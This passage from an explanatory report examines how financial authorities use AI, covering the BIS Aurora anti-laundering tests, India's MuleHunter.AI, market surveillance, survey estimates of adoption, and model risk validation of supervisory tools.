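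The rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone, while the graph neural network found about 80% with the cross-border view. This comparison changes both the model and the data. According to the BIS, machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as the rules within single institutions, so nearly half of the improvement required no data sharing.

Sharing made more difference to false alerts. Most of the models trained on labelled examples produced about 40% fewer false positives than single-institution rules when each institution worked alone, and about 75% fewer with national data. A payment may look strange in one bank's data but ordinary in data that also shows where the money came from.

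These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on real payments. The team planted schemes with a clear network structure, which is what a graph neural network is designed to find. Every scheme ended within 14 days, no record had missing fields, and all institutions used the same format. The team also assumed that laundering patterns would stay the same over time.

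The labels were also unrealistically good, because the team had created every launderer and so knew who they all were. A real authority knows only about the launderers someone has caught, so a model trained on real cases may learn to find the careless ones. The rules in the test were the team's own version of common practice. A bank that has adjusted its rules for years might do better than 25%, although the team did not fine-tune the machine-learning models either.

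The BIS recommended running large real-world pilots alongside existing systems. In *Project Aurora*, a July 2025 description of the project's second phase, the BIS said the phase would include a series of real-world proofs of concept that could grow into a pilot. The BIS still listed this phase as ongoing in October 2025.

The BIS reports that an experiment by Desai and colleagues (2025) with real data from Canada's high-value payment system points to better detection of anomalous payments. Detecting such anomalies is a different task from catching launderers. An anomaly may be a mistyped amount, a technical fault or a sign that a bank is short of cash, all of which the system's operator would want to know about.

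### Pooling data without exposing it

A combined view creates an obvious privacy risk because it puts millions of innocent people's payment records in one place. Aurora tested three techniques that reduce this risk.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. As a toy example, suppose two banks encrypt payments of 300 and 500 by multiplying them by a secret number, 7, to get 2,100 and 3,500. A central computer can add these to get 5,600 without having the secret number, and someone who has it can divide by 7 to get the total, 800. This code is easy to break, but secure versions are far more complicated and produce much larger files. The Aurora team first tried to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption but had to give up because the encrypted data were too large, even with up to 70 gigabytes of memory.

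The team then used homomorphic encryption only for details that identify people, such as account numbers. It protected the other data with local differential privacy, in which each bank adds random noise to its data before sharing it. A payment of 500 might appear as 463 or 541. The noise largely averages out over thousands of payments, but nobody can be sure of the exact amount of any single payment.

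Federated learning lets banks train a shared model without pooling their data. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own payments and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends the updated model back to the banks.

The team combined these techniques in four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
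|---|---|---|
| National pools of protected data | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| One cross-border pool of protected data | About 75% | 80% |
| National pools, with federated learning between countries | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning between institutions, with no pooling | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The reductions are again relative to rules at single institutions. The cross-border pool is the source of the BIS's best-known claims, that Aurora found up to three times as many laundering cases (75% of launderers rather than 25%) and cut false positives by up to 80%. The protection reduced accuracy only slightly, since the same view without it had found about 80% of launderers.

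Federated learning on its own reduced false positives by only 40%, about the same as machine learning had achieved within single institutions without any cooperation. The institutions learned from each other's cases, but each applied the model only to its own payments, so none could follow money from P to R.

Encrypted data can still legally count as personal data, because someone with the key can link them back to a person. A system for catching launderers needs that link, since an alert about an account that nobody can identify would be useless. The BIS therefore says such data may be pseudonymous rather than anonymous, and calls for legal clarity. In federated learning, an attacker might also reconstruct some of the original data from the parameter changes.

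Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, which is one reason the BIS suggests the mix of national pools and federated learning. But under this arrangement, each country still cannot see the part of a network that lies outside its borders. The system also screens everyone's payments, even though encryption limits who can read the data. Lawmakers have to decide whether that screening is proportionate, and for which crimes.

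### MuleHunter.AI in India

The Reserve Bank of India has gone beyond prototypes. Its subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, consulted banks on how they found mule accounts and concluded that fixed rules were slow, raised many false alarms and missed many mules. It built MuleHunter.AI to replace those rules. The tool gives each account a risk score based on its transactions, the customer's profile and patterns learned from fraud elsewhere.

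The RBI developed the tool, but commercial banks run it on their own customers and decide how to respond to a high score. Five banks were using it by August 2025, according to Moneycontrol's *RBI's fraud detection tool MuleHunter AI expands reach* (2025). In April 2026 a senior finance ministry official was still urging banks to adopt it, according to Rediff's *Banks Advised To Use RBI's AI Tool To Combat Cyber Fraud* (2026). By July 2026, 29 banks were using it, according to a ministry answer to parliament reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

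The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said in November 2025 that MuleHunter was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025). That shows banks are using the tool on a large scale, but not how many innocent customers it also flagged or how many mules it missed.

An RBI official has also said that one user, Canara Bank, reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts, Moneycontrol reports. That figure could mean several things. If 95% of flagged accounts belonged to mules, the tool's alerts are highly reliable. If the tool catches 95% of mules and clears 95% of other customers, only about one alert in 1,500 would be right at Ashoka University's rate of 0.0035%. If accuracy means the share of all accounts classified correctly, a tool that never raised an alert would score above 99.99%.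 The RBI could resolve this by publishing how many flagged accounts investigators confirmed as mules, and how many mules they later found among accounts with low scores.

Better training labels may improve the tool. In May 2026 RBIH signed an agreement with India's national cybercrime centre, which will share identifiers from its registry of suspects, according to The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts*. A model trained only on banks' earlier alerts tends to miss the same kinds of mules that the banks missed, and reports from victims and police can reveal some of them.

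RBIH is also piloting a shared system, the Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, with seven banks. The first phase is a registry of suspected mules that banks can check before opening an account. The second phase will score the risk of individual payments in real time, according to the head of the company that will run the platform, interviewed in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026). A bank could then let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one.

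Scoring payments rather than accounts could let a bank stop money before it leaves. But the bank has only moments to decide, and mistakes affect customers immediately. If a system delayed 2% of 10 million daily payments, as in the earlier example, 200,000 payments a day would arrive late.

### How criminals respond

Aurora's assumption that laundering patterns stay the same is probably its least realistic one. According to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026), a news report on research by the fraud-detection company BioCatch, criminals who target Indian consumers increasingly use mule accounts in India instead of abroad. BioCatch links the change to crackdowns on scam centres in Southeast Asia. The company sells tools for detecting mules, so it has an interest in describing the problem as urgent. But the shift illustrates how a model can go out of date, since one that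 learned that stolen money usually goes abroad will give low scores to schemes that keep it in the country.

Criminals can also recruit people who know how a bank's checks work. Indian investigators found that some bank employees had helped to set up mule accounts, and police arrested eight in one case, according to TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026). An employee can enter a plausible occupation and income in the customer's profile, which is part of the information MuleHunter uses. Outsiders can send small sums through several accounts, see which ones the bank blocks and copy the behaviour of the rest.

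Combined data make evasion harder because a launderer who controls one account's behaviour may not control the pattern of activity across the whole network. But money can still leave the network, for example as cash or through a cryptocurrency exchange. Unless investigators also check some low-scoring accounts, they cannot tell whether a fall in alerts means less crime or better-hidden crime.

### Customers flagged by mistake

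A false positive can leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent. In November 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued rules on money mule accounts for payments banks, which take deposits but do not lend. According to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026), the banks must use technology to identify highly suspicious accounts while minimising the risk of flagging genuine ones. They need sufficiently senior approval to block withdrawals, and they must avoid "mechanical application" of blocks to whole accounts. The rules take effect no later than July 2027.

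A bank that blocks money must tell the customer why by the end of the next working day. The customer then has seven days to explain, and the bank has another seven to decide. If the explanation does not convince the bank, it reports the case to the police. If the bank receives no official instruction within 30 days to keep the block, it must lift the block on the 31st day, provided its own further checks are satisfactory. An innocent customer with an unconvincing explanation could therefore wait about 45 days.

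The RBI's September draft would have given customers 20 days to explain, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). The shorter period speeds up the process, but it will be hard on anyone who is travelling, ill or waiting for documents.

Innocent customers need to know which payment triggered an alert so they can explain it, but criminals can use the same information to avoid the next alert. A bank could name the payment without revealing the score or the other signals behind the alert.

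If a bank wrongly adds someone to the shared registry of suspected mules, every other bank that checks it may scrutinize that person more closely or refuse to open an account for them. The registry therefore needs a way to send corrections to all the banks that have used an entry, because correcting it only at the original bank would leave the person under suspicion at the others.

### Watching markets for abuse

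Market regulators look for market abuse mainly in records of orders and trades, which typically show the time, price, size and account, and whether the trader cancelled the order. They can combine these records with company announcements and, in some cases, with traders' emails, chats and recorded calls.

Spoofing, a common form of market abuse, is placing orders without intending to carry them out. Suppose buyers are offering €10.00 for a share. A trader offers to sell 1,000 shares at €10.02, then places orders to buy 50,000 at €9.99. Others take the large orders as a sign that the price will rise, and someone buys the 1,000 shares. Two seconds later, the trader cancels the buy orders.

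Surveillance software can measure how large the cancelled orders were compared with the completed sale, how quickly they were cancelled, and how often the same account repeated the pattern. A high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because firms that continuously quote prices cancel most of their orders as the market moves. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a trader's large buy orders disappear within seconds of a sale on 40 out of 45 occasions.

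To detect insider dealing, the software can compare a trade with the account's history and with later news. An investor who usually buys €5,000 of shares at a time might buy €80,000 of one company's shares three days before a takeover bid. A network model could also link the investor to one of the company's lawyers through a shared address.

Many investors who buy before a bid are just lucky, though. If 20,000 accounts bought the shares in the month before the bid and 20 of their owners had inside information, a system with the error rates from the payments example would flag 16 insiders and about 400 others. Even a correct alert doesn't prove what the trader knew or intended. Investigators often look for that evidence in messages, and a language model can help them find a remark such as "Thursday is definitely happening", which a search for the word "takeover" would miss. The model can also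 misread a joke, so someone has to read the whole conversation.

In October 2026 Michael Selig, the chairman of the US derivatives regulator, said the agency was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies already use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Exposures show how much a firm could lose if prices move, so agencies are monitoring financial risk as well as misconduct.

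Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is among the regulators building AI agents, partly because regulators struggle to hire enough staff, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). In a speech prepared for October 2026, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested that agents could review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). These statements show where regulators are heading, but not how well the tools work.

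News can also point supervisors to misconduct that doesn't show up in trading data. Project Ellipse, a completed BIS prototype, matches names in news articles against a supervisor's watchlist and flags relevant articles in real time. The matching is difficult because a bank may appear under its full name, an abbreviation or a subsidiary's name, and an unrelated company may have almost the same name.

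The BIS says early results suggest such alerts can reach supervisors sooner than traditional channels would. The alerts are less useful if they include many irrelevant articles or if the news is false. Someone who has bet on a bank's share price falling could plant a false story, so supervisors would need to check the source before contacting the bank.

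## How many authorities use these tools

Survey estimates of the share of financial authorities that use AI range from 2% to 89%. All the surveys date from late 2024 or later, so growth in use explains only part of the spread. The rest depends on what counts as use, which technology the question covers and who answers.

Two of the surveys cover central banks as whole institutions, including their research, statistics and IT departments. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers the IFC received from 60 jurisdictions. The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) covers 19 central banks in Asia and the Pacific, where the centre does research and trains central bank staff.

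Most of the others focus on supervision. Prenio asked members of the FSI's suptech network about generative AI. Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues surveyed authorities in developing countries for the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (2025). Central Banking, a trade publication, runs a yearly benchmark and gives the latest results in *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues give results from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, a survey of 148 supervisors, in an article for the ratings and data company S&P Global. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* compares 130 authorities with 352 financial firms.

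| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues (IFC) | September–November 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | Any use of generative AI | 88% |
| Prenio (FSI) | January–March 2025 | 42 authorities | Generative AI in use for supervision | 29% |
| Boeddu and colleagues (World Bank) | 2025 | 27 developing-country authorities, 17 of them in Africa | AI in core supervisory tasks | None of the 17 in Africa |
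| Fernández and colleagues (State of SupTech) | 2025 | 148 supervisors | Sustained use of generative AI | 2% |
| SEACEN Centre | Published January 2026 | 19 central banks | Any use of AI, including pilots | 89% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 authorities | AI at an advanced stage | 19% |
| Central Banking | 2026 benchmark | 35 institutions | Any use of AI for supervision | 74% |

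### Tried, available or required

The reported share of authorities using AI can vary widely within a single survey, depending on what counts as use. Of the 42 authorities in Prenio's survey, 32 (76%) were experimenting with generative AI for supervision, developing a tool or already using one. Only 12 (29%) had a tool in use, and at most of these, supervisors could choose whether to use it. One authority (2%) had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

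Prenio sorts most of the tools into three categories. Basic document processing covers drafting, summarising, translating and extracting information, often with public tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Knowledge management covers chatbots that answer from an authority's own rules and guidance, and tools that let staff query a database in ordinary language. Document review tools assess whether a firm's documents comply with the rules. Most tools in use did basic document processing, which leaves the supervisory judgement to staff. Authorities were developing tools of all three kinds, but their experiments were mostly with knowledge management and document review.

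Two larger surveys roughly fit the same steps:

| | Prenio: generative AI in supervision | Fernández and colleagues: generative AI | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance: any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried (at least an experiment or pilot) | 76% | 34% | 52% |
| Available to staff (at least limited use) | 29% | 18% | 19% |
| Built into the work | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The three figures in the bottom row are similar even though they measure different things. Prenio counted tools that a process requires. The State of SupTech figure covers sustained deployment with continuous improvement, and the Cambridge figure covers authorities that describe AI as transforming the organisation. The percentages also represent only one, three and two authorities respectively.

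The figures in the top row differ partly because of wording. Another 30% of the supervisors in the State of SupTech survey were exploring generative AI but had no pilot. Some of them would probably have told Prenio that they were experimenting. Counting them all would raise the 34% to 64%.

An authority that uses AI somewhere may still do most of its work without it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked about 28 separate tasks. The highest share was for market surveillance, where 31% of the authorities that do this work were piloting or using AI, but only 9% had fully deployed it. The figures were 24% and 5% for inspections and similar supervisory processes, 15% and 6% for checks on whether directors and managers are fit for their posts, and 13% and 4% for system-wide stress tests.

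### Other reasons the surveys disagree

Survey figures for AI use are much higher when they cover a whole central bank than when they cover only supervision. In the SEACEN Centre's survey, 17 of the 19 central banks (89%) used AI, but only eight said they used it for supervision activities. The 17 include one that formally used AI only in its IT department, as a coding assistant.

The IFC's 88% has a similar explanation. According to Araujo and colleagues, central banks used generative AI mainly to write text and code. Only a quarter had several AI applications in production, and most of the rest had a limited number or a few pilots. Prudential supervision was one of the areas where central banks expected a lot from AI but had few projects.

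Adoption figures also depend on which technology they cover. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a financial inclusion partnership based at the World Bank, says at the start that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in developing ones use "AI-powered" suptech. Later, it gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind, with or without AI. The second version is far more plausible, because few authorities in the other surveys use AI regularly.

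Authorities also choose whether to reply, and those with something to report may be more willing to. Prenio's respondents belong to a network for authorities interested in suptech. The SEACEN Centre invited 33 institutions, and 14 did not answer. The true share of the 33 using AI could be anywhere from 52%, if none of those 14 used it, to 94%, if all of them did.

Use of AI in supervision is growing, but the growth is hard to measure. Central Banking reports that the share of authorities using AI for supervision rose from 24% in its 2025 benchmark to about three quarters in 2026. The most common use was summarising, which an authority can start soon after it approves a chatbot, so a fast rise is plausible. But with 35 institutions, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and part of the increase could come from a change in which institutions replied.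 CGAP, citing the State of SupTech survey, reports a slower rise in developing countries, where the share of authorities using generative AI went from 8% in 2023 to 18% in 2025.

In Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning*, half of 44 central banks called AI a key goal of their strategic plans for 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. The IFC's 2024 figures predate much of this activity. In October 2026, the IFC published a newer report, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026).

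### Richer and poorer countries

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 33% of authorities in advanced economies had reached an advanced stage with AI, compared with 10% in developing economies. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 3% had reached that stage, and 85% were still exploring or running pilots.

The World Bank found that none of the 17 African authorities it surveyed used AI for core supervisory tasks, which Boeddu and colleagues define to include collecting data, detecting anomalies, and supervising firms on and off site. Many authorities in the wider sample let staff use ready-made AI tools to draft and summarise documents. Counting this as AI use would have produced a much higher figure.

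Prenio, by contrast, found no marked difference between advanced and emerging economies, probably because of the sample. It included the central banks of Brazil and India, which developed ADAM and MuleHunter.AI, and few authorities without an interest in the subject would have joined the network. A country's income is therefore a poor guide to what a particular authority can do, and experience may be a better one. World Bank staff, summarizing the bank's study for the Cambridge report, note that the developing-country authorities with more advanced generative AI tools had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

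### What holds authorities back

The surveys offered different lists of obstacles, so their rankings are not comparable, but the same few problems recur.

Old IT systems were among the most common obstacles reported in Prenio's survey. Many authorities keep their data in separate systems that do not connect easily, which limits the data an AI tool can use. Renting computing power from a cloud provider could help, but 46% of the authorities in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey used no cloud services. CGAP, drawing on the World Bank survey, reports that 35% of the developing-country authorities surveyed face legal barriers to using the cloud.

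Fernández and colleagues cite BIS research in which authorities using a public cloud were about 47% more likely to have working AI tools. The cloud may not be the cause, since a well-funded authority is more likely to have both.

Data security is a particular concern because supervisors hold confidential information about every bank they oversee. An employee who pastes some of it into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company. Three quarters of the central banks in the IFC survey restricted the use of AI tools, according to Araujo and colleagues. Some blocked outside websites, and others allowed confidential data only in separate, secure systems, often without internet access. These restrictions lower the risk of a leak, but they can cut staff off from the most capable models.

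A skills shortage was the top barrier in the IFC survey. Authorities compete for specialists with private firms, whose pay they often cannot match. CGAP cites a 2024 BIS survey in which nearly 90% of central banks said that recruitment had become harder over the previous five years, especially in fields such as IT, cybersecurity and data science. The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) quotes Harish Natarajan, a World Bank official, as saying that authorities in emerging economies often lack both the data and the skills.

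The cost of the technology seems to matter less than other barriers. It ranked last of the six in the SEACEN Centre's survey, where 47% of central banks named it and 84% named risk management and cybersecurity. Still, five of the central banks had no AI budget. One also complained about procurement laws, which can delay the purchase of AI tools.

Users' distrust matters most when an authority wants to make a tool part of a process. Some of Prenio's respondents expected generative AI to give them more accurate information, yet inaccuracy was also one of the respondents' main worries. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about invented facts when a tool is only an optional reference. This would help explain why so many tools are available to staff and so few are required. A supervisor can ignore a bad answer from an optional chatbot, but errors in a required tool can affect every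 case. Prenio recommends involving supervisors in testing throughout a tool's development, so that they can check its answers before they have to rely on them.

In the State of SupTech survey, 36% of authorities said that generative AI was not yet applicable to their work. Among authorities in the Cambridge survey that do use AI, 63% found its value difficult to measure. Without evidence that AI helps, it is hard to justify moving from a pilot to routine use.

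### Is the gap with financial firms dangerous?

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 40% of financial firms had reached an advanced stage with AI, about twice the share of authorities. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* cited this gap as a reason to doubt that authorities can deal with the risks of powerful models such as Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws. According to The Star, the Cambridge report calls on regulators to adopt AI agents that can act without human oversight, to match the systems they oversee.

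Fernández and colleagues also warn that a widening gap could undermine supervision. They wrote their article with Digital Transformation Solutions, which owns a platform for government technology and so has an interest in authorities adopting more of this technology.

The Cambridge comparison is based on how organisations rate their own progress, and the result depends heavily on the mix of firms. Fintechs, which are financial firms built around new technology, made up 203 of the 352 firms, and 47% of them were at an advanced stage, compared with 30% of traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The gap between traditional institutions and the authorities is about 11 percentage points, roughly half the headline gap.

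Fernández and colleagues give a more dramatic comparison, in which 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI but only 2% of supervisors had achieved sustained deployment. Including limited use raises the figures to 73% and 18%. Firms are then about four times as likely as supervisors to use generative AI, rather than 15 times, but the gap grows from 28 to 55 percentage points.

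Much of the firms' lead is in work that supervisors don't need to match. Four of the five most common uses of AI among firms in the Cambridge survey were back-office functions, such as automating processes and managing data. Software engineering was the most mature use, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. If a bank's programmers write code with AI, its supervisor may need to check the bank's software more closely, but it doesn't need to write code with AI to do that.

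The gap between firms and authorities is harder to dismiss for AI agents, which 52% of firms and 28% of authorities in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting. The figure for authorities may be too high, since Fernández and colleagues found only a handful of supervisors testing agents, mostly on low-risk internal tasks. Supervisors today check whether a bank's own controls work and don't review each loan or payment. If the bank's agents make thousands of decisions an hour, supervisors can't review each of those either, so the bank's controls have to keep up with the agents.

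Supervisors' answers about their own abilities are more worrying than the adoption figures. In the State of SupTech survey, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise new technology. Most authorities also lack data on how firms use AI. Giving every supervisor a chatbot would not change much of this. Hiring people who can test a bank's model, and making sure they can get access to it, would do more good. Using AI teaches staff something about how it fails, which is a good reason to experiment with it, but using it to summarise reports is poor preparation for examining a credit model.

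There is also a case for supervisors deliberately adopting AI slowly. A bank that adopts it early may gain customers or cut costs, and it bears much of the loss if the tool fails. A supervisor has no competitors to beat, and its mistakes can harm the firms and customers affected by its decisions. It has to give reasons for those decisions and may have to defend them in court. Boeddu and colleagues conclude that supervisors should keep the final say over any decision informed by AI and be able to explain it. That is hard to reconcile with using AI agents that act without human oversight.

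Waiting can also save an authority from building its work around a poor tool. The Bundesbank's 2023 system for reading prospectuses, for example, was far less accurate than its successor. NDTV reports that in a survey of ten central banks by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, the banks furthest along in using AI were the most cautious about its risks.

This argument justifies slow deployment, but not inactivity. The surveys count an authority as "exploring" AI whether it is running careful tests or has no staff to run them. An authority has good reason to hold back a language model that rates banks' compliance while nobody knows how many breaches it misses, but less reason to delay a method like Brazil's isolation forest, whose alerts lenders can check.

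## How supervisors test their own models and answer for decisions

Supervisors have told banks for years how to control model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Their guidance doesn't bind the supervisors themselves, but it is a convenient standard for judging how they handle their own tools. Under the guidance, banks should check a model throughout its life, because a sound model can become unreliable when conditions change or when someone uses it for a purpose its developers did not intend.

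### The model risk cycle

US regulators issued the best-known guidance of this kind in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a joint text with two other agencies, replaced it in April 2026. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) sets out the stages more explicitly in its *Guideline E-23* (2025). Together they describe roughly this cycle:

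1. **Inventory.** The institution lists its models, including those it buys. OSFI expects it to search for them regularly, since a department may be using one that nobody has reported.
2. **Risk rating.** Each model gets a rating based on how easily it could go wrong and how much its errors would matter. OSFI counts complexity and autonomy among the factors.
3. **Development record.** The developers write down the model's purpose, data, assumptions, limits and test results.
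4. **Validation.** People who did not build the model examine its design and compare its outputs with what actually happened.
5. **Approval.** A person or committee with enough authority decides whether staff may use the model, and for what.
6. **Monitoring.** Staff keep measuring the model's performance and adjust or rebuild it if performance falls.
7. **Retirement.** The institution withdraws a model that no longer serves its purpose. OSFI expects the inventory to keep a record of it for a reasonable period. The US guidance does not mention this stage.

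The rating determines how much work the other stages require. An isolation forest that flags loan records for checking would rate low, because a lender looks up each one anyway. The same algorithm would rate much higher if its output fed directly into a bank's capital requirement.

The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge" from model validators, which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in a tool the director favours may have the expertise and independence but lack the standing. The Federal Reserve's guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation in urgent cases, provided that the bank tells users about the model's limitations and restricts or closely monitors its use.

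### How the guidance treats generative AI

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current guidance | April 2026, replacing the 2011 text | September 2025, effective May 2027 | 2023 |
| Institutions covered | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions | Firms with approval to use internal models for capital requirements |
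| Generative AI | Outside the scope | Covered as an AI method | No exemption; the principles cover all model types |

The US text excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without that exclusion, many language-model tools would fall outside its definition of a model, which requires quantitative estimates as output. For example, a tool that lists the gaps in a document produces text rather than quantitative estimates. Canada's definition is broader, requiring only "results".

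The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks using generative AI in the US must still manage its risks under the general expectations that apply to any bank. But the new text gives examiners little leverage, because it states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely.

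Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), set out five principles in its 2023 statement SS1/23. The PRA's *PS6/23* limits them to firms with approval to use internal models. The principles do not depend on the technology, but the PRA included factors relevant to AI and intended to build on them in 2026, according to a Financial Institutions News summary of a letter to ministers from Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England.

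Banks have found the cycle hard to apply to AI. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reports from an October 2025 meeting of banks' model-risk heads that early experiments had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports a complaint that traditional validation methods were slowing firms down. Validation can be both inadequate and slow, since a team without a good method for testing a chatbot will tend to take a long time over it.

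### Do authorities follow their own guidance?

The Fed's stress test probably comes closest to the full cycle. Fed staff who do not build the models validate them, and in 2012 the Fed set up a council of outside academics to give independent views on them. The models help set banks' capital requirements, so under the Fed's own guidance they would deserve the most rigorous treatment.

Outside auditors have still found weaknesses. In 2015 the Fed's inspector general found that the Fed could improve how it validated its stress test models. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Fed had concentrated on the risks of individual models and had not applied its model risk principles to the whole system of models. Errors can add up across models. If the mortgage model and the commercial property model both assume that prices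 recover too quickly, each may look acceptable in its own validation even though the bank's total projected losses are far too low. The 2026 guidance calls for banks to assess this combined risk.

Few other authorities publish anything comparable. In the IFC's 2024 survey, Araujo and colleagues found the following:

| Policy on the use of AI | Share of central banks |
|---|---|
| Published | 5% |
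| Internal only | 30% |
| Being drafted | 33% |
| None | 32% |

Individual business areas ran about two thirds of the AI projects, and 39% of the central banks had a central structure for governing AI. An authority without such a structure may struggle with the first stage of the cycle, because nobody has a full list of the tools in use. In emerging economies, 28% of central banks had a function that coordinated AI across the institution, compared with 52% in advanced economies.

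Some central banks reported practices that match parts of the cycle, such as regular audits of AI systems, incident response plans, and measures to stop staff losing skills by relying too much on AI. In March 2026, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues described central banks' AI governance as still evolving in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*. Supervisors still described balancing agility with strong governance as a challenge in November 2026, according to Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say*.

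According to Altiorem's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a BIS report recommends adapting the three lines of defence, a structure many authorities already use. The staff who own and use a tool form the first line, risk control specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. A small authority can find it hard to keep these lines separate. If it employs three data scientists and all three built the tool, none of them can validate it independently. Two such authorities could validate each other's tools if they can lawfully share the test documents.

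In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, and an agency must stop using a tool that doesn't meet them. An agency could decide that a tool that only ranks banks for inspection is not a "principal basis" for its decisions, and so isn't covered, even if the low-ranked banks then get no inspection.

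In a speech, the Bank of England described TRUSTED, its internal framework for assessing whether an AI use is, among other things, targeted, reliable, understood and secure. The criteria are sensible, but the framework does not show how any particular tool scored. Published tests, such as those of the ECB's search system and the Bundesbank's prospectus reader, come mostly from the people who built the tools. In the cycle's terms, they are good development records, but an independent validator would still have to repeat or challenge them.

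### An example: screening recovery plans

Suppose an authority supervises 90 banks and wants a language model to check their recovery plans. The model compares each plan with the rules and lists missing or inadequate elements, such as a proposal to sell a subsidiary without naming a likely buyer. Supervisors will read the sections it flags and skim the rest.

The inventory entry names the tool's owner, purpose and users. It also has to identify what the authority is running. For a regression, the equation and its coefficients are enough. For this tool, the entry has to list the supplier's model version, the instructions, the settings, the number of runs and the software that turns PDF files into text, because a change in any of them could change the results.

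The authority rates the tool as high risk because supervisors plan to skim the sections that raise no alert. A problem the tool misses will probably stay hidden until the next review or crisis. If supervisors read every plan in full, a missed problem would do little harm and the rating could be lower.

The validators need plans with known problems, but none are readily available. Two experienced supervisors therefore read 50 past plans in full without seeing the tool's output. Each spends two days per plan, for a total of 200 working days. The first reader finds 180 material issues and the second finds 170. They have 150 issues in common, so together they find 200.

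These figures also give a rough estimate of how many issues both readers missed. The second reader found 150 of the first reader's 180 issues, or 83%. If that reader also found 83% of all the issues, there were 170 / 0.83, or about 204, so both readers missed about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because an issue that is hard for one reader to find tends to be hard for the other.

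The tool finds 184 of the 200 issues, misses 16 (8%), and raises 116 other alerts. The two readers, each working alone, missed 10% and 15%, so an authority that demanded perfection would reject a tool that missed fewer issues than its staff. The readers should also check the 116 other alerts before anyone counts them all as false positives, since a few may be real issues that both overlooked.

With 200 issues, the 95% confidence interval for the missed-issue rate runs from about 5% to 13%. It should be somewhat wider, because issues in the same plan are not independent. A small test would be much less informative, since a tool that found every issue in a 20-issue test could still be missing one in seven overall.

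With language models, results can also vary from run to run. The tool might miss 16 issues on Monday and 22 on Tuesday, with the same plans and instructions. The validators should therefore repeat the whole test several times, using exactly the procedure that supervisors will use. If supervisors will see only the findings that appear in most of five runs, as in the BIS's screening of bond prospectuses, each test should combine five runs in the same way.

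Before the test, the approving committee decided to reject the tool if its missed-issue rate was above 10% or if the upper end of the interval was above 15%. Setting these limits in advance stops the committee from finding reasons to accept whatever result it gets. The tool passes, but the committee restricts it to recovery plans and requires supervisors to read the full chapter on how the bank would raise cash, where most of the 16 misses occurred.

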